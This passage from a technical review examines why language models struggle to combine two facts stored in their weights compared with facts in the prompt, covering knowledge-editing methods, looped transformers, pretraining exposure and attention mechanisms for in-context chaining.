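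Dai and colleagues chose the layers by looking at which ones produced right answers, so 50.4% is an upper bound. Still, no information came from outside the question, so in that respect their result is better evidence than Shi's patch. They attribute the failure to location because, they say, the fact is available in early or late layers but doesn't reach the middle layers that do the chaining. Shi attributes it to the form in which the fact is stored. A patch into a middle layer can correct both location and form at once.

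Their models also did poorly when they could reason step by step. Qwen2.5-7B had memorized nearly every fact but got only 39% right. Some of these facts were apparently hard to use in any setting, not just within a single forward pass.

### Training the bridge directly

Shi's proposed remedy, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = L_LM + w × (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary loss on the edit sentence and six paraphrases, and w is a weight, which Shi set to 3. The first added term is the distance from the measurements above, now used as something for training to reduce:

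L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

In the Latvian example, s is Lipnitskaya and o is Latvia. The description d(s) is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and h_t(d(s)) is the layer-t hidden state of the model being trained, taken at the phrase's last token. The target e_t(o) is the original model's layer-t hidden state at the end of "This is about Latvia". Shi averages the term over four descriptions, which the model helps to generate.

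Layer t is where the reading window ends (layer 24 for Qwen2.5). Training at layer 10, the last layer where patching in the window is useful, worked less well because the state drifted away from the new entity again in the layers above.

The second term is there to stop other facts from changing:

L_keep = (1/|S′|) × Σ ‖h_t(d(s′)) − h⁰_t(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰_t(d(s′))‖²

S′ is a set of three other people who have a citizenship, |S′| is the number of people in the set, and the sum runs over each person s′ in it. The state h⁰_t comes from the original model, so the term penalizes any change in the network's representation of "the country of citizenship of" those people.

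The training uses no multi-hop questions. On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE reduced the median distance at layer 24 to 0.16 and raised accuracy on the 213 questions from 30% to 71%. The original model scored 54% on the same chains with its unedited facts. Accuracy also rose with the strength of the added terms, from 51% at w = 0.1 to 63% at w = 0.3 and 71% at w = 3.

About a quarter of the test questions contained a training phrase word for word. Accuracy was about the same on the rest (69% on Qwen2.5, against 75% with the overlap), which suggests that the network wasn't just relying on memorized phrases.

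A more serious concern is that Shi counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the first ten tokens. A model could therefore name the bridge first and then the answer, which is a short chain of thought. Under a stricter rule that rejects such answers, Qwen2.5 scored 50% with LEGIBLE, 15% with plain fine-tuning and 35% with its own facts. The ranking is the same under both rules, but the strict figures are a better estimate of how often the model composes facts without writing out the bridge.

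### The rival methods

Several other groups have tried to make new facts usable, and most treat this as a reasoning problem. *CaKE* (2025) trains the model on tasks that make it use the edited fact in a chain. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue explicitly that updating knowledge is a reasoning problem. In their method, a teacher copy of the model answers multi-hop questions with the new fact in its prompt. The model is then trained to reproduce those answers, mostly without the fact in its own prompt.

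*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) had already used the basic idea of such self-distillation to write a single edited fact from a prompt into the weights. Self-distillation is especially relevant to the gap between prompt and weights because it is meant to let the model do with facts in its weights what it can do with facts in the prompt.

Shi compared LEGIBLE with versions of these methods and with five others. BRACE describes the bridge with phrases from the same pool in every training sentence. LRSD, from Dai and colleagues, pulls the state of the first entity in a middle layer towards its state in a later layer. The comparison also includes the two lens losses from Balesni and colleagues, this time applied while training on the edited facts themselves. AlphaEdit, which doesn't use fine-tuning, directly changes the early feed-forward layers at the point where the model processes the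 subject's name.

| Accuracy on the 213 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, own facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| BRACE | 36% | 37% | 36% |
| Logit lens | 29% | 26% | 30% |
| Embedding lens | 26% | 15% | 20% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
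| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The AlphaEdit row is probably the best support for this view that doesn't depend on Shi's own loss. AlphaEdit never trains the bridge phrase, but it stores the fact where the model stores its other facts about the subject, and edited facts then compose almost as often as the model's own. When the edited fact is the second hop, though, accuracy was only 2 to 12%. The edit depends on the subject's name, and in these questions the subject is the bridge, which isn't named. *ACE* reports the same weakness in editing methods generally, with the worst failures on edits that involve an unnamed intermediate subject.

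LRSD did worse than plain fine-tuning here, although Dai and colleagues found that it nearly doubled chaining accuracy on two smaller Qwen2.5 models. Shi's version may have trained the model too aggressively. Afterward, Llama 3 answered only 7% of the unrelated questions whose answers it had known before, so its 11% in the table may reflect general damage to the model more than a flaw in the idea behind LRSD.

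The comparison with self-distillation is also limited because the experiments differed. Shi used about five multi-hop questions per edit on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Gao and colleagues wrote background stories for each fact and used models of 32 and 70 billion. Gao's results partly support Shi's side of the argument. On questions that needed two or three new facts, with no written reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 36.5% after plain fine-tuning and 71.9% with the full method. A version of the teacher method that used only single-hop questions scored 62.5%, so most of the gain came without any practice in multi-hop reasoning.

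Shi also compared different targets for the added loss, changing nothing else. Qwen2.5 scored 71% when the target was the state for reading the name "Latvia". When the target was the direction that makes the model output the name, the three models scored 22 to 23%, as Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. But Qwen2.5 scored 67% with a state taken from a prompt that leads the model to copy the name, and that state makes the model output the name nearly every time. A state can evidently serve as both output and input, so the two roles don't inherently conflict.

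The teacher's hidden state was also a poor target. Shi took it from the bridge phrase in a model that had the new fact in its prompt, and training towards it gave 25% on Qwen2.5. A model with the fact in its prompt may not form a representation of the entity at that phrase, because it can attend to the name elsewhere in the prompt. If so, the model succeeds by a different mechanism, and there is no reason to expect that copying its hidden states into the weights would help.

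### How far the view reaches

Shi's paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody has yet published an independent replication. On its largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, LEGIBLE scored 78%, against 38% for plain fine-tuning and 61% for the model's own facts. The effect therefore shows no sign of shrinking with model size, but 14 billion parameters is still small.

An edited fact also has to compete with the old one, and *KELE* attributes failures on multi-hop questions to remnants of the old knowledge that pull the model back to its original answer. Answers like "Rome" for gelato's country fit that explanation as well as they fit Shi's. But old knowledge can't explain every failure, because models also failed on Russ, who had no earlier spouse for them to fall back on. If new facts are stored in an unusable form, LEGIBLE should also help with invented people, and it did on chains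 from an invented person to a real entity.

In all of Shi's tests, the bridge is an entity that the model already knew, such as Latvia. Latvia appeared in many contexts in the model's training data, so there was a good hidden state to aim for and a second fact that the layers could retrieve from it. Hay has no such state, and no second fact that the layers could retrieve from one. Zhang and colleagues found that in their small networks the bridge could be represented well while the second fact was stored in the wrong form. When a network learns only the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers can do the whole lookup from the word "Hay", so the upper layers just turn the result into an output and never learn to retrieve the fact from a hidden state for Hay.

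Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the same single facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing two-hop questions improved substantially, even though the extra training included no two-hop examples. This supports the general idea that a model can learn a fact but store it in an unusable form, but here the remedy applies to the second fact. Correcting only the bridge, as LEGIBLE does, may not be enough for two invented facts.

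The most difficult objection to this view is that the original models composed their own knowledge only about half the time on Shi's questions. Bad fine-tuning can't explain that, because the models learned these facts in pretraining.

Shi answers that pretraining often leaves facts in the same unusable form. To test this, Shi retrained Qwen2.5 with LEGIBLE on first-hop facts already stored in its weights, so the training added no new information. Neither the second-hop relations in the test questions nor their wording for the bridge had appeared in the training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. After LEGIBLE, the model correctly answered about three quarters of the 50 questions it had originally missed. When Shi rewrote all 213 facts together instead of one at a time, accuracy rose only from 75% to 81%.

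This is decent evidence that a better bridge would help with natural facts too. Shi's other evidence is weaker. Shi tested Qwen2.5 with the logit lens on 1,302 books and other works whose authors it could name. The author's name was among the ten most likely tokens 78% of the time at the end of a phrase like "was written by", but almost never at the bridge in "The person who wrote … died in". However, the logit lens detects words that the model is about to output, and Shi argues that an entity can be usable even when the model isn't about to name it. Patching the author into the bridge raised two-hop accuracy only from 27% to 39%, so the model still answered most of those questions incorrectly with the right entity in place.

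The repair also works one fact at a time. Shi fitted a single linear transformation on half of the authors to make the states at bridge phrases usable, but it did nothing for the other half. Rewriting 120 facts of one relation moved the model's other facts of that relation only from 54% to 56%. If pretrained facts fail because they are in the wrong format, they don't share one format that a general correction could fix. A network that had learned how to compose such facts would presumably not need each one rewritten.

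## The view that composing from weights must itself be learned

Shi had to repair facts one at a time, as one would expect if the network had never learned a general way to chain the facts in its weights. On this view, chaining stored facts is a separate skill, which a network can lack however many single facts it stores. Predicting a sentence that states one fact takes only one lookup, so training on such sentences doesn't teach the network to do a second. Training does help with chaining facts in the prompt, because almost any long text gives a model practice at retrieving names from earlier in the passage.

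### A table of scores

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out the mathematics for models simple enough to allow proofs. In the simplest case, the model reads one entity and gives a score to every entity that might come next. Its weights then amount to a table, with a row for each entity it can read and a column for each entity it can output. The probability of C after A depends only on row A:

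P(C | A) = exp(score of C in row A) / Σ exp(score of x in row A)

The sum runs over all entities x. Training on "A → B" changes only row A. It raises the score of B by η(1 − p) and lowers the score of every other entity by η × p, where η is the step size and p is the probability the model gave that entity before the step.

Suppose that Russ, Hay and Showing are the only entities, that all scores start at 0, and that η is 0.9. Each entity then starts with a probability of one third. After one step of training on Russ's marriage and one on Hay's birthplace, the scores are:

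| Entity the model reads | Score of Russ | Score of Hay | Score of Showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Hay | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Showing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "Russ", the model now gives Hay a probability of 55%, while Showing has fallen from 33% to 22%. Training on Hay's birthplace didn't raise Showing's probability here, because it changed only Hay's row. More training on the same two facts lowers it further. Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. As training continues, the probabilities of B after A and of C after B approach 1, while the probability of C after A stays at or below 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The bottom row of the table also shows why the model fails on reversed facts. The model hasn't been trained on what follows "Showing", so it gives Hay no higher probability than any other token.

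In a real network the rows aren't fully separate, because the vectors for different entities overlap and a change meant for one entity slightly alters the scores for others. For reversals, Zhu and colleagues put a limit on how much this can help. With random vectors, they showed that with high probability

(reversal loss now / reversal loss at the start) ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

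where vectors with more dimensions allow a smaller ε. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reversal loss is still at least 93% of what it was.

The more serious limitation is that this model does only one lookup. If it could find Hay in Russ's row and then look in Hay's row, it would find Showing at the top. Chain of thought does this by writing "Hay" and reading it back. A one-layer network can't do the second lookup without writing out the first result, so the proof shows only that ordinary training doesn't put the answer directly into Russ's row, not whether a deeper network learns to go from one row to the next. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs of entities in both directions and 60 pairs in one direction. The network did no better than random guessing on the missing direction of those 60. But that experiment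 also concerned reversals, and they leave the theory of deeper networks to future work.

The argument is about how training changes the weights, so it doesn't apply to facts in the prompt, which a model reads without changing its weights. A network must still learn to match the two occurrences of "Hay", but that routine is the same for every name, so training on some names carries over to new ones. Zhu and colleagues also report that the reversal failure does not occur when the fact is in the prompt.

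### The order of the layers

A deep network has enough layers for a second lookup, but the second fact has to be stored in a later layer than the one where the first lookup finishes. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation for wrong answers to two-hop questions in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), after finding that models could represent the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and still answer incorrectly.

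If facts are spread over the layers at random, order alone should leave accuracy near 50%, and Balesni and colleagues add that this is a lower bound, because a network may store a fact in several places. Suppose it holds m copies of the first fact and n copies of the second, each in a random layer. The chance that at least one copy of the first comes before at least one copy of the second is

1 − m! n! / (m + n)!

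This gives 50% with one copy of each and 83% with two.

Facts may not be spread at random, though. If single-fact training puts every fact into the same few layers, the order could be wrong nearly every time. The experiment in which Llama learned the marriages in lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones tests this possibility. A third stage trained all layers on two-hop questions, and Balesni and colleagues ran the three stages twice to keep Llama from forgetting earlier material. They also ran a control with the same stages but with all layers trained throughout. Training in stages made Llama worse at single facts and at written reasoning, though it could still do both. Putting the facts in the right order did not produce correct direct answers, so a network evidently needs something more.

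### Facts that the network has practised using

Zhang and colleagues identified what may be missing. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, which gives 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all of these, plus 273,600 two-hop facts that combined only 38,000 of them. The remaining 5% of single facts appeared only on their own.

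There are four ways to build a new two-hop question from these facts:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Seen only alone | Almost 0% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Almost 0% |

The network first memorized the two-hop examples and only much later learned to answer new combinations of practised facts. Later still, it learned to answer questions that started from an unpractised fact. It never improved on questions that ended with an unpractised fact, even after 3.5 million training steps.

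Zhang and colleagues used patching to check whether the first lookup was at fault. Their network represented the bridge entity by layer 5. They replaced its hidden state there with the state that the same entity had in a different single fact, and checked whether the network still answered correctly. Early in training it usually didn't, so the network must have been representing the same entity differently in different contexts. Later in training, states from practised facts became interchangeable, at about the time that the network learned to answer new combinations of those facts. States from unpractised facts became interchangeable after that, as accuracy rose on questions that started from such facts. Random noise in the same position ruined the answers, which shows that the network was using that state.

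So the first lookup worked, even for facts the network had seen only on their own. To see what went wrong afterwards, the researchers tested whether a linear transformation could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. It did so almost perfectly for single-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into an output. The fit at layer 5 was much worse for two-hop questions.

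Blocking attention supported the same conclusion as the poor linear fit, which could have other causes. When the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from attending to the entity in a single-hop question, accuracy hardly changed, but it fell almost to zero when they stopped those layers from attending to the bridge in a two-hop question. Blocking attention in the lower layers had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy much more on single-hop questions than on two-hop ones. The upper layers look up a fact only when it is the second hop, so they learn a fact only if the training data uses it as a second hop.

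This may be why the right order didn't help Llama. Balesni and colleagues got the upper layers to learn the birthplaces, but from text that contained the word "Hay". Those layers were never trained on the hidden state that the lower layers form for "Russ's spouse". Zhang and colleagues largely repaired the failure by retraining only the upper layers on single facts, but they took the hidden states for the entities from two-hop examples, so these had the form that the upper layers would receive in a question.

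The table also fits Llama's other results. Llama had seen every fact in the 243 test triplets only on its own, which corresponds to the bottom row. In the experiment where Llama got about 20% right, the new fact came first and the second fact came from pretraining, which may well have trained Llama to use it.

### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers fail because they lack facts that the lower layers have, giving both the same weights should help. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of a network share their weights with the bottom four, so a hidden state passes through the same four layers twice. Whatever the network learns for the first lookup is then available for the second.

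Accuracy rose from almost 0% to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised, and to 84% when both facts were. An appendix gives about 60% for the second case, so the exact gain is uncertain. The researchers compared the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the network reads the entity's name. The two were unrelated in the ordinary network (cosine of about 0), but in the looped network their cosine was 0.81, so the bridge had nearly the same form as an entity the network had just read.

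Teaching the upper layers the facts without sharing weights worked less well. Extra training in which the upper four layers received the entities' input vectors raised accuracy to nearly 100% when only the second fact was unpractised, but reduced it to about 6% when only the first fact was unpractised. The drop apparently occurred because training the upper layers on the same facts in two forms interfered with what they had learned before.

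The looped network also did reasonably well on facts from Wikidata. It correctly answered 66% of questions that combined two facts absent from its two-hop training, or 62% with a design based on Llama. It still needed a great deal of two-hop training, but what it learned applied to facts that this training had not included, whereas the ordinary network needed two-hop training on each second fact. Learning to compose from the weights may therefore involve both a general routine for doing a second lookup and, unless the layers share weights, a copy of each fact in the layers that do it.

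### Practice with some people and not others

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026) tests the same idea with English sentences. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They split the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy were in the same group as them. The pretraining text could include two-hop statements about one group, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford," but only single facts about the other.

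When the text contained no two-hop statements, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Versions with up to 774 million parameters did no better on two-hop questions. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions raised the score only to 8%, even for the group that those questions were about.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of additional pretraining text. With the best mixture, the network correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from the exposed group whose questions it had not seen in fine-tuning. For the unexposed group, it still got only about 1% of two-hop questions right, although it got 82% of single-hop questions right. A Llama-style network of the same size scored 78% on two-hop questions for the exposed group and 1% for the unexposed group.

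The 1% is strong evidence that these networks can't compose facts about people they have seen only in single facts, but the 76% is much weaker evidence that exposure taught them to compose. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't mention keeping them out of pretraining. If the pretraining data included a sentence saying that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, a network can answer the question about the friend's birthplace by recalling that sentence.

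Two other results suggest that this happened. On their own, statements that also named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") gave a score of 2%, against 54% for the same kind of statement without the name. If the network were learning to go through Delia Crane, naming her shouldn't have lowered the score. And with the best mixture, the network answered only 60% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both single facts. If both figures come from the same test, it did better when it was missing one of the facts, which makes no sense if it was composing them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned associations with particular people rather than a reusable method. The score on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% in every case.

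### How much two-hop text a network needs

The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop examples for every practised fact, because earlier work on grokked transformers (those trained far past memorization) had found a threshold of about 5.4. They also cite an experiment by Abramov and colleagues (2025) with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions where the ratio is about 0.5. Adding links to raise the ratio to 6.25 let a network answer new combinations of practised facts, but not of unpractised ones.

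By this standard, Balesni and colleagues gave Llama very little training in composing invented facts. They used 1,386 single facts and 450 two-hop facts, a two-hop to single ratio of 0.32. They acknowledge that this ratio may have been too low, and that it isn't clear whether the ratio in pretraining text is higher. Their failure to teach latent composition with 450 examples is therefore weak evidence about whether more examples would work.

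The required numbers are large because each extra hop multiplies the number of combinations. In the artificial world of Zhang and colleagues, each entity leads to 20 others, so 40,000 single facts make 800,000 two-hop facts and 16 million three-hop facts. Training included 38% of the roughly 722,000 two-hop facts that use only practised facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports similar conclusions from two other studies. According to that paper, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that language models can learn silent reasoning over k hops, but need training data that grows exponentially with k. It also cites *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* as showing that a network can use a fact as the second hop only if that fact appeared in a multi-hop query during training.

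### Writing the inferences into the training data

A model that reasons well from its prompt could write the missing two-hop text itself. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers first gave the model the same data either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, though the prompt held only an eighth of the documents when the set was very large. In both cases they scored the same few possible answers by the probability the model gave them, which partly reduces the advantage of seeing the candidates in a prompt.

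The largest test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. If dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony", the model has to combine the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony to conclude that gruds are rony. The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles. Overall, the model did better with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but this advantage almost disappeared for categories when the articles said only which larger category they belonged to.

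The researchers then asked a model to extend the training data. It rephrased and reversed single sentences. Given the full collection and one chosen document, it also wrote out whatever followed from combining them. After fine-tuning on the original and added text, Gemini often did as well as it had with the documents in the prompt, and sometimes better.

An experiment with Berglund's fictional celebrities shows why the added text helps. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored near zero on reversed questions because it always ranked names that had come last in training sentences above other names. The table of scores predicts this, since training raises a name's score only in the position where the model has to produce it. Rewriting the sentences puts the other names in that position too.

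When the added text says that gruds are rony, the model can recall that conclusion as a single fact. The model did compose the original facts, but it did so before training, with those facts in its prompt. The experiment supports the claim that the original facts alone are not enough for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the extra text teaches latent composition. The number of combinations also grows too quickly for anyone to write them all out for a large body of knowledge.

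### Small networks and natural text

The clearest evidence for this view comes from networks that are tiny by current standards: one layer in the proofs, 8 layers in the artificial world, and at most 774 million parameters for the invented people. A much larger ordinary network might find a routine that carries over to facts it has never practised using, though nobody has shown this. The researchers who invented the people argue that size doesn't matter, because no number of parameters can make up for a missing training signal. But what a network learns from a given text also depends on how it is built. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary and looped networks can learn very different things from the same kind of training data. Among their looped networks, the one with 4 layers got only about 10% right when both facts were unpractised, and deeper ones did better.

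Large models do compose many well-known facts, and they may have learned to do so from natural text. A newspaper article that gives the birthplace of the chancellor's husband without naming him contains a two-hop statement, and pretraining text must contain a great many of these. The study of invented people leaves open whether related facts in long natural documents could replace deliberate two-hop training. If they can, the view explains why the large models tested by Detkov and colleagues answered many two-hop questions from memory, since famous people and places appear in such sentences more often than others.

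But this view is hard to test on large models because companies rarely publish their pretraining data. Without the data, one can always explain a failure as too little practice and a success as enough. Also, a sentence that gives practice in combining two facts states the result, so the model may remember the result instead of combining the facts.

LEGIBLE improves two-hop answers without any two-hop training data, but it may not be a counterexample, because it changed the first fact in each chain and left the second as pretraining had stored it. The second facts concerned places like Latvia, which the models may already have practised using. The upper-layer training by Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the strict form of the view, because it made unpractised second facts usable by training on them one at a time. Apparently a fact doesn't have to appear in a two-hop example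 if the layers that need it can learn it in some other way. But Zhang and colleagues started with a network that had already trained on 273,600 two-hop facts, and they alternated the new training with more of the old. They didn't test whether the method would work on a network with no practice in composing facts.

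## The view that the comparison does not isolate the composing step

Both views so far treat prompt scores as evidence that large models can compose facts, which a sceptic can dispute. If a model chains two facts from its prompt nearly every time but fails with the same kind of facts in its weights, both views attribute the failure to how training stored the facts or to a missing ability to do a second lookup among them. But accuracy from the weights is r × c, where r is the chance of retrieving both facts and c is the chance of combining them, and the prompt score measures c only if combining works equally well in both places.

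There are three reasons to doubt that the comparison isolates the composing step. Models sometimes also fail to compose facts that are in the prompt. When they succeed, they may use a different mechanism from the one needed for facts stored in the weights. On a few tasks, networks do better from the weights than from the prompt.

### Failures with every fact in the prompt

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, argue that combining facts is the main obstacle wherever the facts are. They object that the usual compositionality gap includes cases where the model barely knows the facts, since a model may answer a single-fact question correctly in one wording and not in another. They therefore count a wrong answer as a failure to compose only if the model passes two checks:

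- It answers correctly in every wording of each fact that the question needs. Each fact has four wordings.
- It answers each sub-question correctly on its own, in the form in which the full question uses it.

The failure rate is the share of wrong answers among the cases that pass both checks. Adding the check on wordings lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unreliable knowledge therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the failures that the usual method counts.

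The main benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of historical events, which models answer from memory. Some questions involve putting events in order, and others involve picking the event that fell within a given period. When a question needed two dates, Qwen3-8B missed none of the 17 cases that passed the checks, Qwen2.5-7B missed 12% of 25, and DeepHermes-3, a model trained on another model's written reasoning, missed 47% of 19. All three were about equally accurate on the single facts. When a question needed six dates, every model the researchers could test failed at least two thirds of the time.

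To test whether recall was to blame, Yu and colleagues put invented facts about family relations, map positions and numerical differences in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt. This test used only the check on sub-questions, which 36 of 165 cases passed. They report that the model still got the full question wrong in 32 of those 36 cases (88.9%), and conclude that the problem is "assembly, not lookup". If that holds in general, the prompt condition can't be used to prove that composing works.

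But the 88.9% doesn't match the paper's own breakdown. The number of failures in each row below is calculated from the paper's percentage for that task.

| Task | Cases | Passed the check | Then failed the full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship, mother's line | 33 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Kinship, father's line | 33 | 9 | 6 (66.7%) |
| Position, eastward | 33 | 12 | 11 (91.7%) |
| Position, northward | 33 | 6 | 5 (83.3%) |
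| Numerical difference | 33 | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| Total | 165 | 36 | 28 (77.8%) |

A rate of 88.9% would require 32 failures, but the rows add up to 28, which is 77.8%. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62 to 88%. The failure rate is still very high, so neither the error nor the small sample accounts for it.

The 129 excluded cases are a bigger worry. In each of them, the model got at least one sub-question wrong although the prompt contained the facts it needed. Either Qwen2.5-7B had trouble reading single facts from this kind of prompt, which makes it a poor subject for a test of combining them, or the grader, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, made mistakes. One of the researchers checked the grading on a sample of answers to the historical questions and found that Gemini had accepted only 24% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers. At that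 rate, a model that answered everything correctly would seem to fail 76% of the time, which is close to the total in the table. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, and invented names should be easier to grade than dates, so the grader probably did better on the prompt test, though nobody knows by how much.

The prompt questions were also harder than the one about Russ's spouse. Yu and colleagues compare the prompt result with failure rates of 55 to 100% from memory "at matched depths". Since Qwen2.5-7B failed only 12% of two-fact questions from memory, the prompt questions apparently needed more than two facts. The result also comes from a single 2024 model with 7 billion parameters. The much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested got at least 94% of chains in the prompt right at up to three hops, although they too did much worse on long chains.

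These results are compatible if models reliably chain two or three facts from a prompt but do worse on longer chains. The objection would then apply to long chains, but not to two-hop questions that a model reliably answers from its prompt. At six hops, a model may score badly whether the facts come from the prompt or from memory, in which case the comparison can't show whether recall is an additional problem.

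Yu and colleagues also have evidence that composing can improve while knowledge of the facts stays the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, on questions that needed two or four dates. Failures at four dates fell from 70% to 25%, while the model's knowledge of single facts hardly changed. However, the training set had 120 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has with two or four dates. Their larger training sets, with 210 and 300 questions, match the benchmark in the same way. Yu and colleagues may therefore have tested the model largely on questions it had trained on. That would also explain why failures at eight dates, which this training left out, fell only from 81% to 74%.

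None of this directly measures silent reasoning, because the standard instructions asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before each answer. When Qwen3-8B could write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, it corrected 13 of 18 failures at four dates, 7 of 10 at six and 3 of 4 at eight. The failures therefore seem to come more from too little room to reason than from an inability to combine facts, and that limit would affect facts from the prompt and from the weights alike.

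### How attention chains two facts in a prompt

Perfect prompt scores wouldn't fully answer the sceptic either, because a model might chain facts in its prompt by a method that doesn't work for facts in its weights. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a small transformer to chain facts in its prompt and worked out its method layer by layer.

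Each prompt held five two-hop chains. The facts were bare pairs of symbols, like "Russ Hay" and "Hay Showing", and the prompt ended with the first symbol of one chain, like "Russ". Pairs from different chains could be mixed together, but a chain's first fact always came before its second. The researchers reassigned the symbols for every prompt, so the network had no facts to memorize. It had three layers, each with a single attention unit, and after training it worked as follows:

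1. In the first layer, the second name in each pair copies the name before it. The hidden state for "Hay" in "Russ Hay" now also contains Russ, and the one for "Showing" also contains Hay.
2. In the second layer, the "Russ" at the end of the prompt attends to the position that has copied Russ. That position is "Hay", so Hay enters the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
3. In the third layer, the end of the prompt attends to the position that has copied Hay. That position is "Showing", which becomes the answer.

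This method needs one layer for copying and one for each hop, so k hops take k + 1 layers. Earlier theoretical work described a method that needs fewer layers for long chains, but the network didn't learn it.

When Guo and colleagues skipped all of the network's feed-forward layers, its accuracy stayed nearly the same. The network therefore chained facts without the layers that a model would probably rely on most to recall them.

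#### From guessing to chaining

Before it found this method, the network spent roughly the first 400 training steps learning to name the end of some chain at random, which is right one time in five. It could do this without following any chain. A bridge entity like Hay occurs twice, once as the second name in a pair and once as the first, while an end like Showing occurs only as a second name. The network added up all the second names and subtracted the first names that came before them. This cancelled out the bridges and left the five ends with about equal probability.

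After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues built a model with only three parameters, α, β and γ, which measure how far training has developed the three steps above. They approximate the share of attention that goes to the right position as

S(u, M) = e^u / (e^u + M)

where u is the score of the right position and M is the number of other positions, which all score 0. The strength of each step is then

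w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(β × w₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γ × w₁ × w₂, 2N)

where N is roughly half the number of positions in the prompt. The second step depends on the first, and the third depends on both. Take N = 10 and β = 5. If α is 0, w₂ is only 7%, but if α is 5, it is 84%. Improving one step has little effect while the others are weak, so training makes almost no progress at first. Once all of them begin to work, each makes the others more effective. In a simulation, the three-parameter model stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then improved suddenly. It had no way to guess among the chain ends, and it skipped the slow early improvement that the real network had shown. Guo and colleagues take this as support for their account of both stages.

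They found signs of the same two stages in pretrained models. In one example, Llama 2 7B read two statements with invented names, one placing a species in a genus and the other placing that genus in a family, and had to name the species' family. Adding one distractor chain of the same form halved the probability it gave to the right answer. The family at the end of the distractor chain became about as probable as the right one, so the model was close to guessing. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B also failed when the prompt contained distractors.

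The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain each. Afterwards it usually chose the right answer even with four distractor chains. If it had only learned to reject one wrong chain, it should have done worse with four. One would expect this result if fine-tuning made it match names, as in the small network.

#### What the shared step shows

 

The small network shows that a transformer can chain facts in its prompt without recalling anything, so a perfect score on facts in the prompt doesn't show how well the same network would combine two facts it had recalled. Shi trained Qwen2.5 towards the hidden states of a model with the fact in its prompt, and the poor results also suggest this.

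But the small network had no facts in its weights, so it did not need its feed-forward parts. A pretrained model may use them even when the facts are in the prompt. Also, the evidence that large models match names in the same way comes mainly from their answers rather than from tracing their attention layer by layer.

The two routes also share a step. After the second layer, the position that began as "Russ" holds Hay, and the third layer uses this hidden state to find Showing. A network that recalls both facts has to do something similar, but its second lookup is in the weights instead of at another position in the prompt. Success with the prompt therefore shows that a network can form a bridge entity internally and use it for another lookup, but not that it can use that hidden state to look up facts in its weights.

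### Tasks on which the weights do better

On some tasks, networks do better when the facts are in their weights than when they are in the prompt. This should never happen if putting the facts in the prompt only made the task easier by removing the need for recall.

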